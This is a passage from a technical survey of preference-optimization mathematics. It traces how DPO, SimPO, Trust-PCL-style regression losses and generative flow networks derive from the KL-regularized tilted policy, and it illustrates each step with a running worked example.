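Without the logarithm, the equation is linear in $z$, which makes it far easier to solve than the usual equations of optimal control. Text generation meets the condition, since adding a token to a text produces exactly one new text. At the prompt, $z$ is the partition function $Z(x)$. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the exponentiated value in such problems as a "path integral", which for a language model is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the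 reference policy. It also describes a duality between these problems and Bayesian inference.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to *inverse* reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. Many rewards can explain the same behavior, and a constant reward makes any behavior optimal. When the environment has no randomness, their approach assumes that the expert follows a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Economists had arrived at related models by supposing that unobserved shocks influence people's choices. The two fields worked independently, and as late as 2021, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues reported previously unknown connections between the two fields' methods in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*.

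Soft Q-learning combined the soft value equations with neural networks in 2017. A year later, Sergey Levine's tutorial presented the general framework of *control as inference*. For a single response, the framework introduces an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The reference policy is the prior over responses, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior once the event is observed. In the example, the likelihoods of A, B and C are $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1}$ and 1 (scaled so that none exceeds 1). Multiplying them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and renormalizing gives the tilted policy again.

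### KL penalties as Bayesian inference

In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune sequence-generation models, under the name "conservative fine-tuning". In 2019, they applied it to dialogue as "KL-control". By 2022 the penalty was standard in RLHF, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley thought few people understood the reason for it (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022).

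They begin with the case without a penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward sequence, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the training algorithm explores perfectly. This collapse is therefore a different problem from reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. With the penalty, training becomes *variational inference*, the search for the distribution closest to a posterior among those a network can represent. This follows from the identity in the previous section, by which the objective divided by $\beta$ equals $\log Z(x)$ minus the KL divergence from the policy to the tilted policy.

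Statisticians call $\log Z(x)$ the log evidence and the whole difference the evidence lower bound, which is the usual objective of variational inference. The equivalence is exact. Korbak and colleagues credit the general framework to Levine.

They separate two decisions the developer makes: what distribution to aim for and how to approximate it. Suppose a developer wants to ban response A and otherwise leave the model alone. The target distribution gives A zero probability, B 0.75 and C 0.25. The developer could train a policy toward this target, or sample from the original model and discard every A. If the result is bad, it helps to know whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

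Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, and that some methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. But this conclusion applies only to reinforcement learning that maximizes reward alone. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning already has the same objective and optimum, and its practitioners consider it reinforcement learning. The Bayesian vocabulary is also used loosely. In ordinary inference, a model of how the data arose fixes the likelihood, whereas here the developer chooses $\beta$, which sets the strength of the "evidence". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings. It also doesn't explain why reward has been observed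 to grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a more practical doubt, citing experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. In those experiments, an explicit KL penalty increased the learned reward at a given KL distance but not the true reward, so stopping early worked about as well. The formal result probably does not cover training that relies on early stopping, and it does not show how close a real run comes to the posterior.

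### Deriving direct preference optimization

A reward model trained on preference pairs minimizes the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the difference in rewards into the Bradley-Terry probability that $y_w$ wins. RLHF fits $r$ with this loss and then searches for the tilted policy. Rafailov and colleagues merge the two stages. Let $h_\pi(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ between a policy and the reference. Solving the tilted-policy formula for the reward, as in the previous section, gives $\beta\,[h_{\pi^*}(y)+\log Z(x)]$, and they substitute this for both rewards in the loss. The intractable sum $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the two responses answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$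 with the network being trained, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The running example confirms the algebra.

| Response | Reference | Tilted policy | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
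| C | 0.100 | 0.343 | 1.23 | 2 | 2 |

Each log-ratio is 0.77 lower than the corresponding reward, but the gaps of 1 are unchanged, and the preference model depends only on these gaps. Labelers who follow this model choose B over A 73% of the time, and the tilted policy predicts the same rate.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all log-ratios are zero and the model gives the two responses in every pair an even chance of being preferred. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong preference. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 once the gap between their scaled log-ratios reaches 1 in favor of the preferred response. If 73% of labels favor B over A, the updates in the two directions balance at a gap of about 1. Rafailov and colleagues report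 that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

They also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so rewards that differ only by such an amount form a family of interchangeable rewards. Exactly one member of each family equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio between a policy and the reference, namely the one whose partition function is 1. In the example, that member assigns rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. This is the precise meaning of the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

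DPO did as well as PPO or better in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. As judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts were better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

### Looking for the step before 2023

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, calls the closed form "well-known" and cites Ziebart and Levine. *Direct Preference Optimization* had described its insight as using the mapping between rewards and optimal policies to turn a loss over reward functions into a loss over policies. This requires solving for the reward and inserting the result into a preference model, two steps that the earlier literature treats differently.

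Solving for the reward was not new. In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, recovered an expert's cost function along with the policy, using the fact that in their setting the policy determines the cost uniquely. Two years before DPO, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the general answer for entropy-regularized problems. Their first theorem states that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for exactly the rewards of the form

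$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $v$ can be any function of the state. Every choice of $v$ gives a different reward with the same optimal policy.

DPO's inversion is a special case. A model that writes one response and stops has no next state, so we can set $\gamma=0$. The translation from entropy to KL then replaces $r$ with $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the term $\beta\log Z(x)$.

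Cao and colleagues, however, wanted to predict how an agent would act in a changed environment, which requires the actual reward, so the free function $v$ was an obstacle. They showed how to remove it by observing the same agent under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Later work has also focused on identifying the reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one of the compatible rewards by a least-squares rule and bounds the error in estimating it. The free function is harmless for DPO because it cancels in the comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

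Two papers posted shortly before DPO in May 2023 came even closer. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) derive the reward as a log-ratio between a policy and a prior, plus soft-value terms. They credit Cao's group and a 2019 paper by Alexis Jacq and colleagues with a similar inversion. Their method first trains a policy to imitate an expert. It then treats the log-ratio as a reward for which this policy is already optimal, and runs reinforcement learning to improve the policy in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The inversion is the same as DPO's, but this method uses it to obtain a reward for reinforcement learning. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) scales up the method in robotics, with the same log-ratio as its reward.

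*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) extends IQ-Learn, a 2021 imitation-learning method, to learn from preferences. Stefano Ermon coauthored IQ-Learn and later DPO. For a fixed policy, the reward equals $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted value of the next state, so a network that represents $Q$ also implicitly represents the reward. Hejna and Sadigh substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and train $Q$ directly on human comparisons. On robotics tasks, the method was competitive with a standard approach and used 278,537 parameters instead of 348,426 because it had no reward network.

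Their method still needs reinforcement-learning-style updates because it compares stretches of behavior that can begin and end in different states, so the values of those states do not cancel. It also needs a penalty on the size of the implied rewards, because adding a constant to every reward raises $Q$ without changing the preferences, and $Q$ could otherwise grow without limit. DPO avoids this problem because its probabilities must sum to one.

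Hejna and Sadigh call DPO "just an instantiation" of their method, inverse preference learning, and derive it in an appendix as the one-step case. The claim holds if one uses a particular reinforcement-learning algorithm, drops the penalty and rewrites $Q$ in terms of the policy. But they discuss DPO by name as concurrent work, so the appendix cannot show that anyone had the DPO loss first.

| Work | Reward written in terms of | Learns from | Reinforcement learning still needed? |
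|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Policy and a free value function | A known policy | Theory only, no training method |
| Watson and colleagues, May 2023 | Policy, prior and soft values | Demonstrations | Yes |
| Hejna and Sadigh, May 2023 | Q-function and next-state value | Preference pairs | Yes, in its updates |
| Rafailov and colleagues, May 2023 | Policy, reference and partition function | Preference pairs | No |

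This comparison supports a narrow version of the claimed contribution. The closed form, its inversion and the preference model were all available by 2021, and two groups thought of dropping the reward network at about the same time. But none of the earlier works discussed here puts a policy's log-ratio into a preference model, the step that removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. That step takes two lines of algebra for someone who knows all three components, but the researchers who had the inversion were using it to study a different problem.

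### Each token as an action

DPO treats a whole response as one action, whereas RLHF with PPO treats each token as an action. In their 2024 follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues connect the two views. Let the state $s$ be the text so far and let $V$ include the reference policy. The soft value equations then give, for each token $a$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

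Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate values, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, and the value of the prompt cancels between the two responses in a pair because it is the same for both. This leaves the original DPO loss. The algorithm does not change, because the log-probability of a response was always the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

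The new reading is about what the individual terms mean. Suppose each response in the running example has two tokens, and B and C start with the same token but A starts with a different one.

| Choice | Reference | Tilted policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of B and C | 0.400 | 0.721 | 0.59 |
| Second token of B | 0.750 | 0.525 | −0.36 |
| Second token of C | 0.250 | 0.475 | 0.64 |

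The shared token gets a credit of 0.59 because it leads to better responses than A. B's second token then gets −0.36 because choosing it rules out C. The totals for B and C are 0.23 and 1.23, as before. A label on complete responses can thus determine how much credit each token gets, if training reaches the optimum.

There is little evidence that real training does this. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios differed at the erroneous tokens and stayed similar elsewhere. The paper presents this as a qualitative example and does not measure how often it happens.

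"From $r$ to $Q^*$" also concludes that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, with its logits as the $Q$-values. Cao's theorem already implies that every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward. The 2024 proof adds the case that applies to text, where responses have finite length and there is no discounting. The result does not limit how strange that reward may be.

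A more useful consequence is that ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the most likely ones, should bring gains similar to those from search guided by a learned value function. Guided search looks for the sequence of tokens with the most reward, including the reference policy's log-probability, plus the value of the final state. At the optimum, this is the most probable sequence under the DPO policy. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew very long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implied reward.

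The paper also offers an explanation for a puzzling observation: during DPO training, the probability of the *preferred* responses often falls. For any trained policy,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le0$$

In the running example the average is −0.27, even though B and C both become more likely. Developers often create the reference policy by training on the preferred responses. To the extent that the reference policy matches the distribution of those responses, any change to the policy must lower their average log-probability. This argument is correct, but it applies to any method that changes the policy, so it has little to do with DPO or maximum entropy. It doesn't predict how far the probability falls or whether the lost probability goes to better responses.

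### SimPO and the missing reference

If DPO comes from the KL-regularized objective, what does the same derivation give with plain entropy? Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, work this out. The reward becomes $\beta\log\pi(y|x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the preference loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)$$

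This is DPO with a uniform reference, so it needs no reference model in memory. It closely resembles simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Yu Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2024 without such a derivation. Çağatan and Akgün credit Yixin Liu and colleagues with noticing the link between this type of reward and maximum entropy.

Çağatan and Akgün title their derivation "SimPO is the Maximum Entropy RL", which overstates the connection. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the preferred response to win by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that neither feature follows from maximum entropy. They treat both as practical additions that leave the connection intact, but both change the optimum. If labelers prefer B to A 73% of the time, the loss without a margin is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by 1, and a margin of 1 raises that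 gap to about 1.65. Without these two features, the loss is a special case of DPO, but the full SimPO loss only resembles DPO.

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online training, where the policy learns from its own samples. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, and changed only the regularizer. They divided the bonus by response length because longer responses accumulate more entropy.

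At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which worked well with the KL penalty, every entropy-regularized model soon overoptimized: its learned reward kept rising while its summaries got worse. A rate ten times lower stabilized the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but the smaller one did just as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point at any tested setting, even with very tight PPO-style clipping. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it stabilized the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration ran only once and on a single task, so the odd ordering by size may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the contrast with the KL penalty at the higher learning rate.

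The formulas suggest a reason. For a sampled response, the KL penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward. This term becomes large when the policy favors text that is very unlikely under the reference model, so it discourages the policy from producing such text. The entropy bonus adds $-\beta\log\pi$, which depends only on how unlikely the text is under the policy. Under a uniform reference, a random string of tokens has the same prior probability as a fluent summary of the same length.

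SimPO may avoid this problem because it trains on a fixed dataset. In a DPO run with the 1-billion-parameter model, Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference policy's average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin could plausibly replace that gap. In online training, the policy can begin to generate texts unlike those for which the constant was adequate.

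## Why do several recent regression losses match a method from 2017?

DPO compares two responses because labelers supply only comparisons. Often, though, a checker or a reward model gives each response a numerical reward, and the formula that DPO inverts then provides a regression target for each response on its own. Ofir Nachum and colleagues at Google Brain built reinforcement-learning algorithms on this idea in 2017. Since 2024, several groups have published losses for language models and image generators that use the same equation.

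### One equation for every response

Write $h_\pi(y)$ again for the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Rearranging the formula for the tilted policy gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y)=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The right-hand side is the soft value of the prompt, $V(x)$, and it doesn't depend on the response. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is therefore the same number for every response. To turn this into a training method, define the residual

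$$\delta(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,h_\pi(y)-V(x)$$

and minimize its square. In the running example, with $\beta=1$, the soft value is $\log 2.154\approx0.767$.

| Response | Reward | Residual before training | Log-ratio of tilted policy | Residual at tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.767 | −0.767 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0 |

Before training, all log-ratios are zero, so each residual is the reward minus 0.767. Gradient descent on the squared residual moves each response's log-probability in the direction of its residual, so it lowers A's and raises B's and C's.

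The equation holds for each response separately, so a squared residual can use samples from an older version of the model, a different model or a person. The REINFORCE gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, and responses from another source give the wrong average unless the developer reweights them. If the data cover all possible responses and the network can represent the tilted policy, that policy minimizes the squared loss whatever the source. It is the only policy that makes the residual zero for every response, because the probabilities must add up to one, which forces $V(x)$ to equal $\beta\log Z(x)$.

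### Path consistency learning and Trust-PCL

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues derived this equation in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for agents that take many actions, with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. For a single action, the soft value before it minus the discounted soft value after it equals the reward minus $\beta\log\pi$. Adding these equations along a sequence of actions cancels all the values except those at the two ends, as in the token-level reading of DPO. The result holds along any path, even one a good agent would never take, so they called the method *path consistency learning* (PCL). They used it to train agents on both fresh and stored experience.

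The 2017 paper acknowledged that soft values and softmax policies had a long history, and presented the multi-step equation and its use as a loss as new. It also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function satisfying the equation everywhere must be optimal. The paper noted that if the environment responds randomly, squaring the error from a single sampled outcome gives a biased estimate of the true squared error. In text generation the environment doesn't respond randomly, so this problem doesn't arise.

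A few months later, *Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) added a penalty on KL divergence from an earlier version of the policy to stabilize training on simulated robots. Without discounting or an entropy bonus, its residual for a complete episode is exactly $\delta$, where $r$ is the episode's total reward and $\pi$ is the probability of its whole action sequence. The paper also uses the tilted policy and its partition function, both for whole episodes, to work out which penalty coefficient would produce a desired KL divergence.

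Trust-PCL matched or beat the paper's implementation of TRPO on all six control tasks. On one of the harder tasks, which used a simulated four-legged robot, Trust-PCL's best average reward within 10 million steps was 6,104, compared with 4,348 for TRPO. The training curves average the best four of five runs. Trust-PCL's main advantage came from reusing stored experience. A version that relied mostly on fresh experience also reached good rewards but needed far more interaction with the environment.

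### Handling the unknown soft value

The recent losses differ mainly in how they deal with $V(x)$, which, like $Z(x)$, nobody can compute exactly for a language model.

One option is to learn the unknown constant, as Trust-PCL does with a second network. Direct reward optimization, which Pierre Richemond and colleagues introduced in May 2024, applies this approach to language models. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a score, and the loss is half the squared residual. This loss is a special case of Trust-PCL's in which the whole response is one action and the reference policy stays fixed. In the same month, *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced *relative trajectory balance*, which also learns the constant.

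Another option is to cancel $V$. REBEL (Zhaolin Gao and colleagues, 2024) and contrastive policy gradient (Yannis Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) both sample two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt $x$. Let $q(y)=r(x,y)-\beta h_\pi(y)$ be the part of the residual that doesn't involve $V$. Both methods minimize the squared difference between $q(y)$ and $q(y')$, up to scaling, so $V$ drops out as $Z$ does in DPO. Their losses differ mainly in the reference policy, which REBEL resets to the current policy at the start of each round and contrastive policy gradient keeps fixed.

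Learning and cancelling are more closely related than they look. For a fixed policy, the best constant $V$ is the average of $q$ over the data, and the remaining error is the variance of $q$. A variance is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws:

$$\min_V\,\mathbb E\big[(q(y)-V)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(q(y)-q(y'))^2\big]$$

If the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, the paired loss is therefore twice the loss that remains when $V$ is fitted perfectly. The choice between them is practical, since learning $V$ requires an extra network while the paired loss requires an extra response per prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues use the middle expression in some of their experiments, computing the variance over a batch to avoid learning the constant. They credit the idea to VarGrad, a 2020 method for variational inference.

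The Kimi loss, whose reference is the current policy, approximates the soft value by the mean reward of several sampled responses. In the running example this means using 0.5 in place of 0.767. The approximation is good when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the rewards, because

$$\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]\approx\mathbb E[r]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}$$

At $\beta=10$ the soft value in the example is 0.523, so the mean is nearly right. At $\beta=1$ the error changes the optimum. With the true mean as the baseline and responses sampled from the reference, the loss works out to

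$$\mathrm{Var}(q)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)^2$$

The second term is an additional penalty for moving. In the example, the loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.330, 0.393 and 0.276, while the tilted policy gives them 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. The next round starts from the new policy, so this shortfall slows progress but doesn't stop it. Huang and colleagues, whose convergence guarantees for such losses were mentioned earlier, also analyze a version that removes the bias by replacing the mean with the normalizer.

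The error has no effect on the average gradient if every response comes from the current policy. The gradient is then an average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$, and a constant times $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The bias appears once training takes several steps on the same batch or uses older data, which is when regression losses are most attractive.

A\*-PO, which Kianté Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates the soft value before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate will be too low if the best responses are so rare that the sample misses them. In the running example, a sample of eight responses would miss C 43% of the time.

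| Method | Soft value | Reference policy | Correspondence to Trust-PCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward optimization | Learned | Fixed | Special case |
| Relative trajectory balance | Learned | Fixed | Special case |
| REBEL | Cancelled with pairs | Current policy, each round | Shared optimum |
| Contrastive policy gradient | Cancelled with pairs | Fixed | Shared optimum |
| A\*-PO | Estimated from reference samples | Fixed | Special case, if the estimate is exact |
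| Kimi, with normalizer | Estimated from current samples | Current policy, each round | Special case, if the estimate is exact |
| Kimi, with mean reward | Replaced by the mean reward | Current policy, each round | Resemblance within a round |

These grades compare the losses with Trust-PCL's when both use the same reference policy and treat a response as one complete episode.

### Flow networks and reinforcement learning

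Relative trajectory balance has the best-documented history of these methods, and that history starts in a separate literature. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced *generative flow networks* in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), motivated partly by molecule design. They wanted a sampler that would produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive reward $R$, so it would find many good candidates instead of one.

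The sampler builds an object piece by piece. The possible ways to build it are like a network of pipes carrying water from a single source. Each partial object is a junction where as much water leaves as arrives, and each finished object drains an amount equal to its reward. If the sampler chooses each step in proportion to the flow through each outgoing pipe, it reaches each finished object with the desired probability. The total flow from the source is the partition function.

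Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with reward $\log R$ and $\beta=1$ solves the same problem if there is only one way to build each object, so that the network is a tree. Molecules usually break this condition because attaching the same fragments in different orders can produce the same molecule. The reinforcement-learning policy gives each *path* a probability proportional to $R$, so an object with two paths is twice as likely as an equally good object with one. If three molecules are equally good, and one has two paths while the others have one each, it makes up half of the samples instead of a third.

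The 2021 paper proved the connection for trees and warned of this bias in other cases. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the founders had since concluded that the equivalence held only for trees, and shows how to extend it. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward of $\log P_B$, where $P_B$ is the probability that a chosen "backward" rule assigns to the previous partial object, given the new one. Along each path to an object, these probabilities multiply to a product, and the products for all the paths add up to one, so the object's weight is divided among the paths instead of being counted once for each. In the three-molecule example, each of the two paths gets an extra $\log\frac12$. With this correction, the optimal reinforcement-learning policy is identical to the flow network's, and the soft value of a partial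 object is the logarithm of the flow through it.

The correction also explains why the reinforcement-learning baselines did poorly in the 2021 experiments. They lacked these intermediate rewards and weighted the entropy bonus incorrectly, so they converged to the wrong distribution. With both problems fixed, a variant of soft Q-learning matched the target distribution over molecules better than two of the three flow-network losses in most task settings, and it found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of the three.

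Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) recall in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that researchers had long thought the general connection superficial. They then matched the losses themselves. *Trajectory balance*, a widely used flow-network loss from 2022, compares the probability of building an object forward with the probability implied by the reward and the backward rule. Deleu and colleagues proved that, with the corrected rewards, PCL's loss equals the trajectory balance loss multiplied by $\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. Others had already noticed a similarity. For instance, *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) calls the two analogous on trees.

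In experiments on three kinds of problems, the two losses performed similarly. On six datasets of evolutionary trees, the correlation between a tree's log-probability and its reward differed by at most 0.04 between the two losses. Since the losses are the same, these gaps must come from chance or implementation details. A similar gap between two methods with different names may therefore not mean that the methods differ.

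Text written from left to right forms a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Language models therefore need no correction, and the founders had already established the link for trees in 2021.

### The same loss under two names

Venkatraman and colleagues were mainly interested in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other object over many small denoising steps. They wanted to fine-tune such a model so that it samples from its original distribution multiplied by a reward, for instance to make a general image model draw only a chosen digit. Their loss for a path ending in object $x$ is

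$$\mathcal L_{\text{RTB}}=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(\text{path})}{R(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{path})}\right)^2$$

In September 2025, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, proved the equivalence by changing variables. Write the flow-network reward as $R=e^{r/\beta}$ and the constant as $\log Z=V/\beta$. The expression inside the square becomes $-\delta/\beta$, so

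$$\delta^2=\beta^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{RTB}}$$

They write $\alpha$ for the temperature. We can check this with response C before training, using $\beta=2$ and a current guess of $V=0.5$. The squared residual is $(2-0.5)^2=2.25$. In the flow-network version, $\log R=1$ and $\log Z=0.25$, so the loss is $0.75^2=0.5625$, a quarter of the squared residual.

A constant factor doesn't move the minimum, and it affects the policy the same way a different learning rate would. The word "equivalent" in the title still needs qualifying, because relative trajectory balance is a special case of Trust-PCL, the 2017 method. Trust-PCL as published also allows discounting, an entropy bonus and losses on parts of a path, and its reference lags behind the policy. Relative trajectory balance matches Trust-PCL when those options are off and the reference is fixed. When the path is a text, relative trajectory balance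 is also the direct reward optimization loss, up to a constant factor.

The equivalence conflicts with one reason Venkatraman and colleagues gave for a new loss. They reported that "RL methods with tuned KL regularization yield inaccurate inference". They illustrated this with a diffusion model trained on 25 equally weighted clusters of points in the plane, and a reward that kept nine of the clusters and gave them new weights. Relative trajectory balance reproduced the nine clusters well. REINFORCE with a KL penalty got their weights visibly wrong, and without the penalty it collapsed onto a few of them.

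Deleu and colleagues traced the problem to the reward. A flow network's reward is the exponential of the reward used in reinforcement learning, and the original experiment gave REINFORCE the flow-network version. The tilted policy therefore exponentiated the reward twice, and no algorithm that optimized this objective correctly could have found the intended distribution. In the running example, the same mistake would replace the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and raise response C's probability under the tilted policy from 34% to 96%.

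With the reward corrected, REINFORCE recovered the nine clusters about as accurately as relative trajectory balance, judging by plots of the samples. The same run included two other changes. REINFORCE now learned from the same exploratory samples as relative trajectory balance, with weights to compensate for the mismatch with its own policy, and the KL penalty became part of the reward, where a baseline could reduce its noise. The mathematics establishes that the original reward was wrong. The rerun refutes the claim that the failure is inherent in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

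The same confusion affects another supposed advantage. Venkatraman and colleagues wrote that their method needs no coefficient to balance reward against divergence, whereas the REINFORCE baseline needed careful tuning. With the correct reward, that coefficient is the temperature of the target distribution, so specifying the target also sets the coefficient.

In some of the larger experiments, relative trajectory balance was even closer to older methods. For the digit and CIFAR-10 image tasks, Venkatraman and colleagues trained only on samples from the current model. Deleu and colleagues show that in this case, once the reward is correct, the gradient of relative trajectory balance equals that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty, up to a constant factor and the choice of baseline. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between generated and real images (lower is better) was 0.47 for relative trajectory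 balance and 0.53 for the KL-regularized comparison method, with standard deviations across classes of 0.14 and 0.16. If this gap is real, it must come from the reward, the baseline or the tuning. The released code for the comparisons also used plain REINFORCE, without the clipping that the published comparison methods normally include.

The correction came from the same research community. Yoshua Bengio coauthored both papers and the 2024 proof that trajectory balance matches PCL. The later team and most of the earlier one worked at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. The 2024 diffusion paper cites neither PCL nor Trust-PCL.

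### What the flow-network view added

Nachum's group tested Trust-PCL on small networks that controlled simulated robots. Venkatraman and colleagues needed additional techniques to make the same loss work on large pretrained diffusion models. The loss doesn't require gradients through the sampling process, so they could save memory by computing gradients for only some of the denoising steps. They could also take a high-reward sample, add noise to it step by step, and train on the reversed path, which gives the model examples it would rarely find by itself.

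The researchers applied the method to problems that the 2017 papers had not considered. One was filling in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story with a diffusion language model. The trained model scored 0.025 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the original sentence, compared with 0.014 for prompting the same model. Both scores are low, and the researchers describe the generated sentences as generally poor because the original model was weak. On standard robot-control datasets, the method performed about as well as the best existing approaches on most tasks but clearly worse on some.

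PCL by itself would oversample objects that can be built in several ways. The more general contribution of flow networks is a backward rule that corrects this. Text generated left to right can be built in only one way, so it needs no correction, and language-model training gains less from this part of the theory than molecule design does.

The equivalence also let researchers apply ideas from PCL to flow networks. One version of PCL uses a single network for both the policy and the soft values, while flow-network researchers had always used separate models for the corresponding quantities in their losses on partial paths. Deleu and colleagues found that a single network performed about as well with fewer parameters. By June 2026, *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) could present the equivalence as background and use the flow-network losses as baselines.

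## Is training on the best samples reward-weighted regression?

The losses descended from Trust-PCL fit a policy's log-ratios to numerical rewards. An older method for obtaining the tilted policy, which roboticists call reward-weighted regression, needs only samples, weights and the loss that developers already use to train on demonstrations. Many language-model methods look much the same. They generate several responses, keep the good ones and train on them.

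### Reward as a likelihood

Geoffrey Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure adjusts the probability of each action according to the payoff it brings, without following a gradient. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) gives conditions under which the procedure always raises the average reward, even when it makes large changes. The proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a 1977 statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

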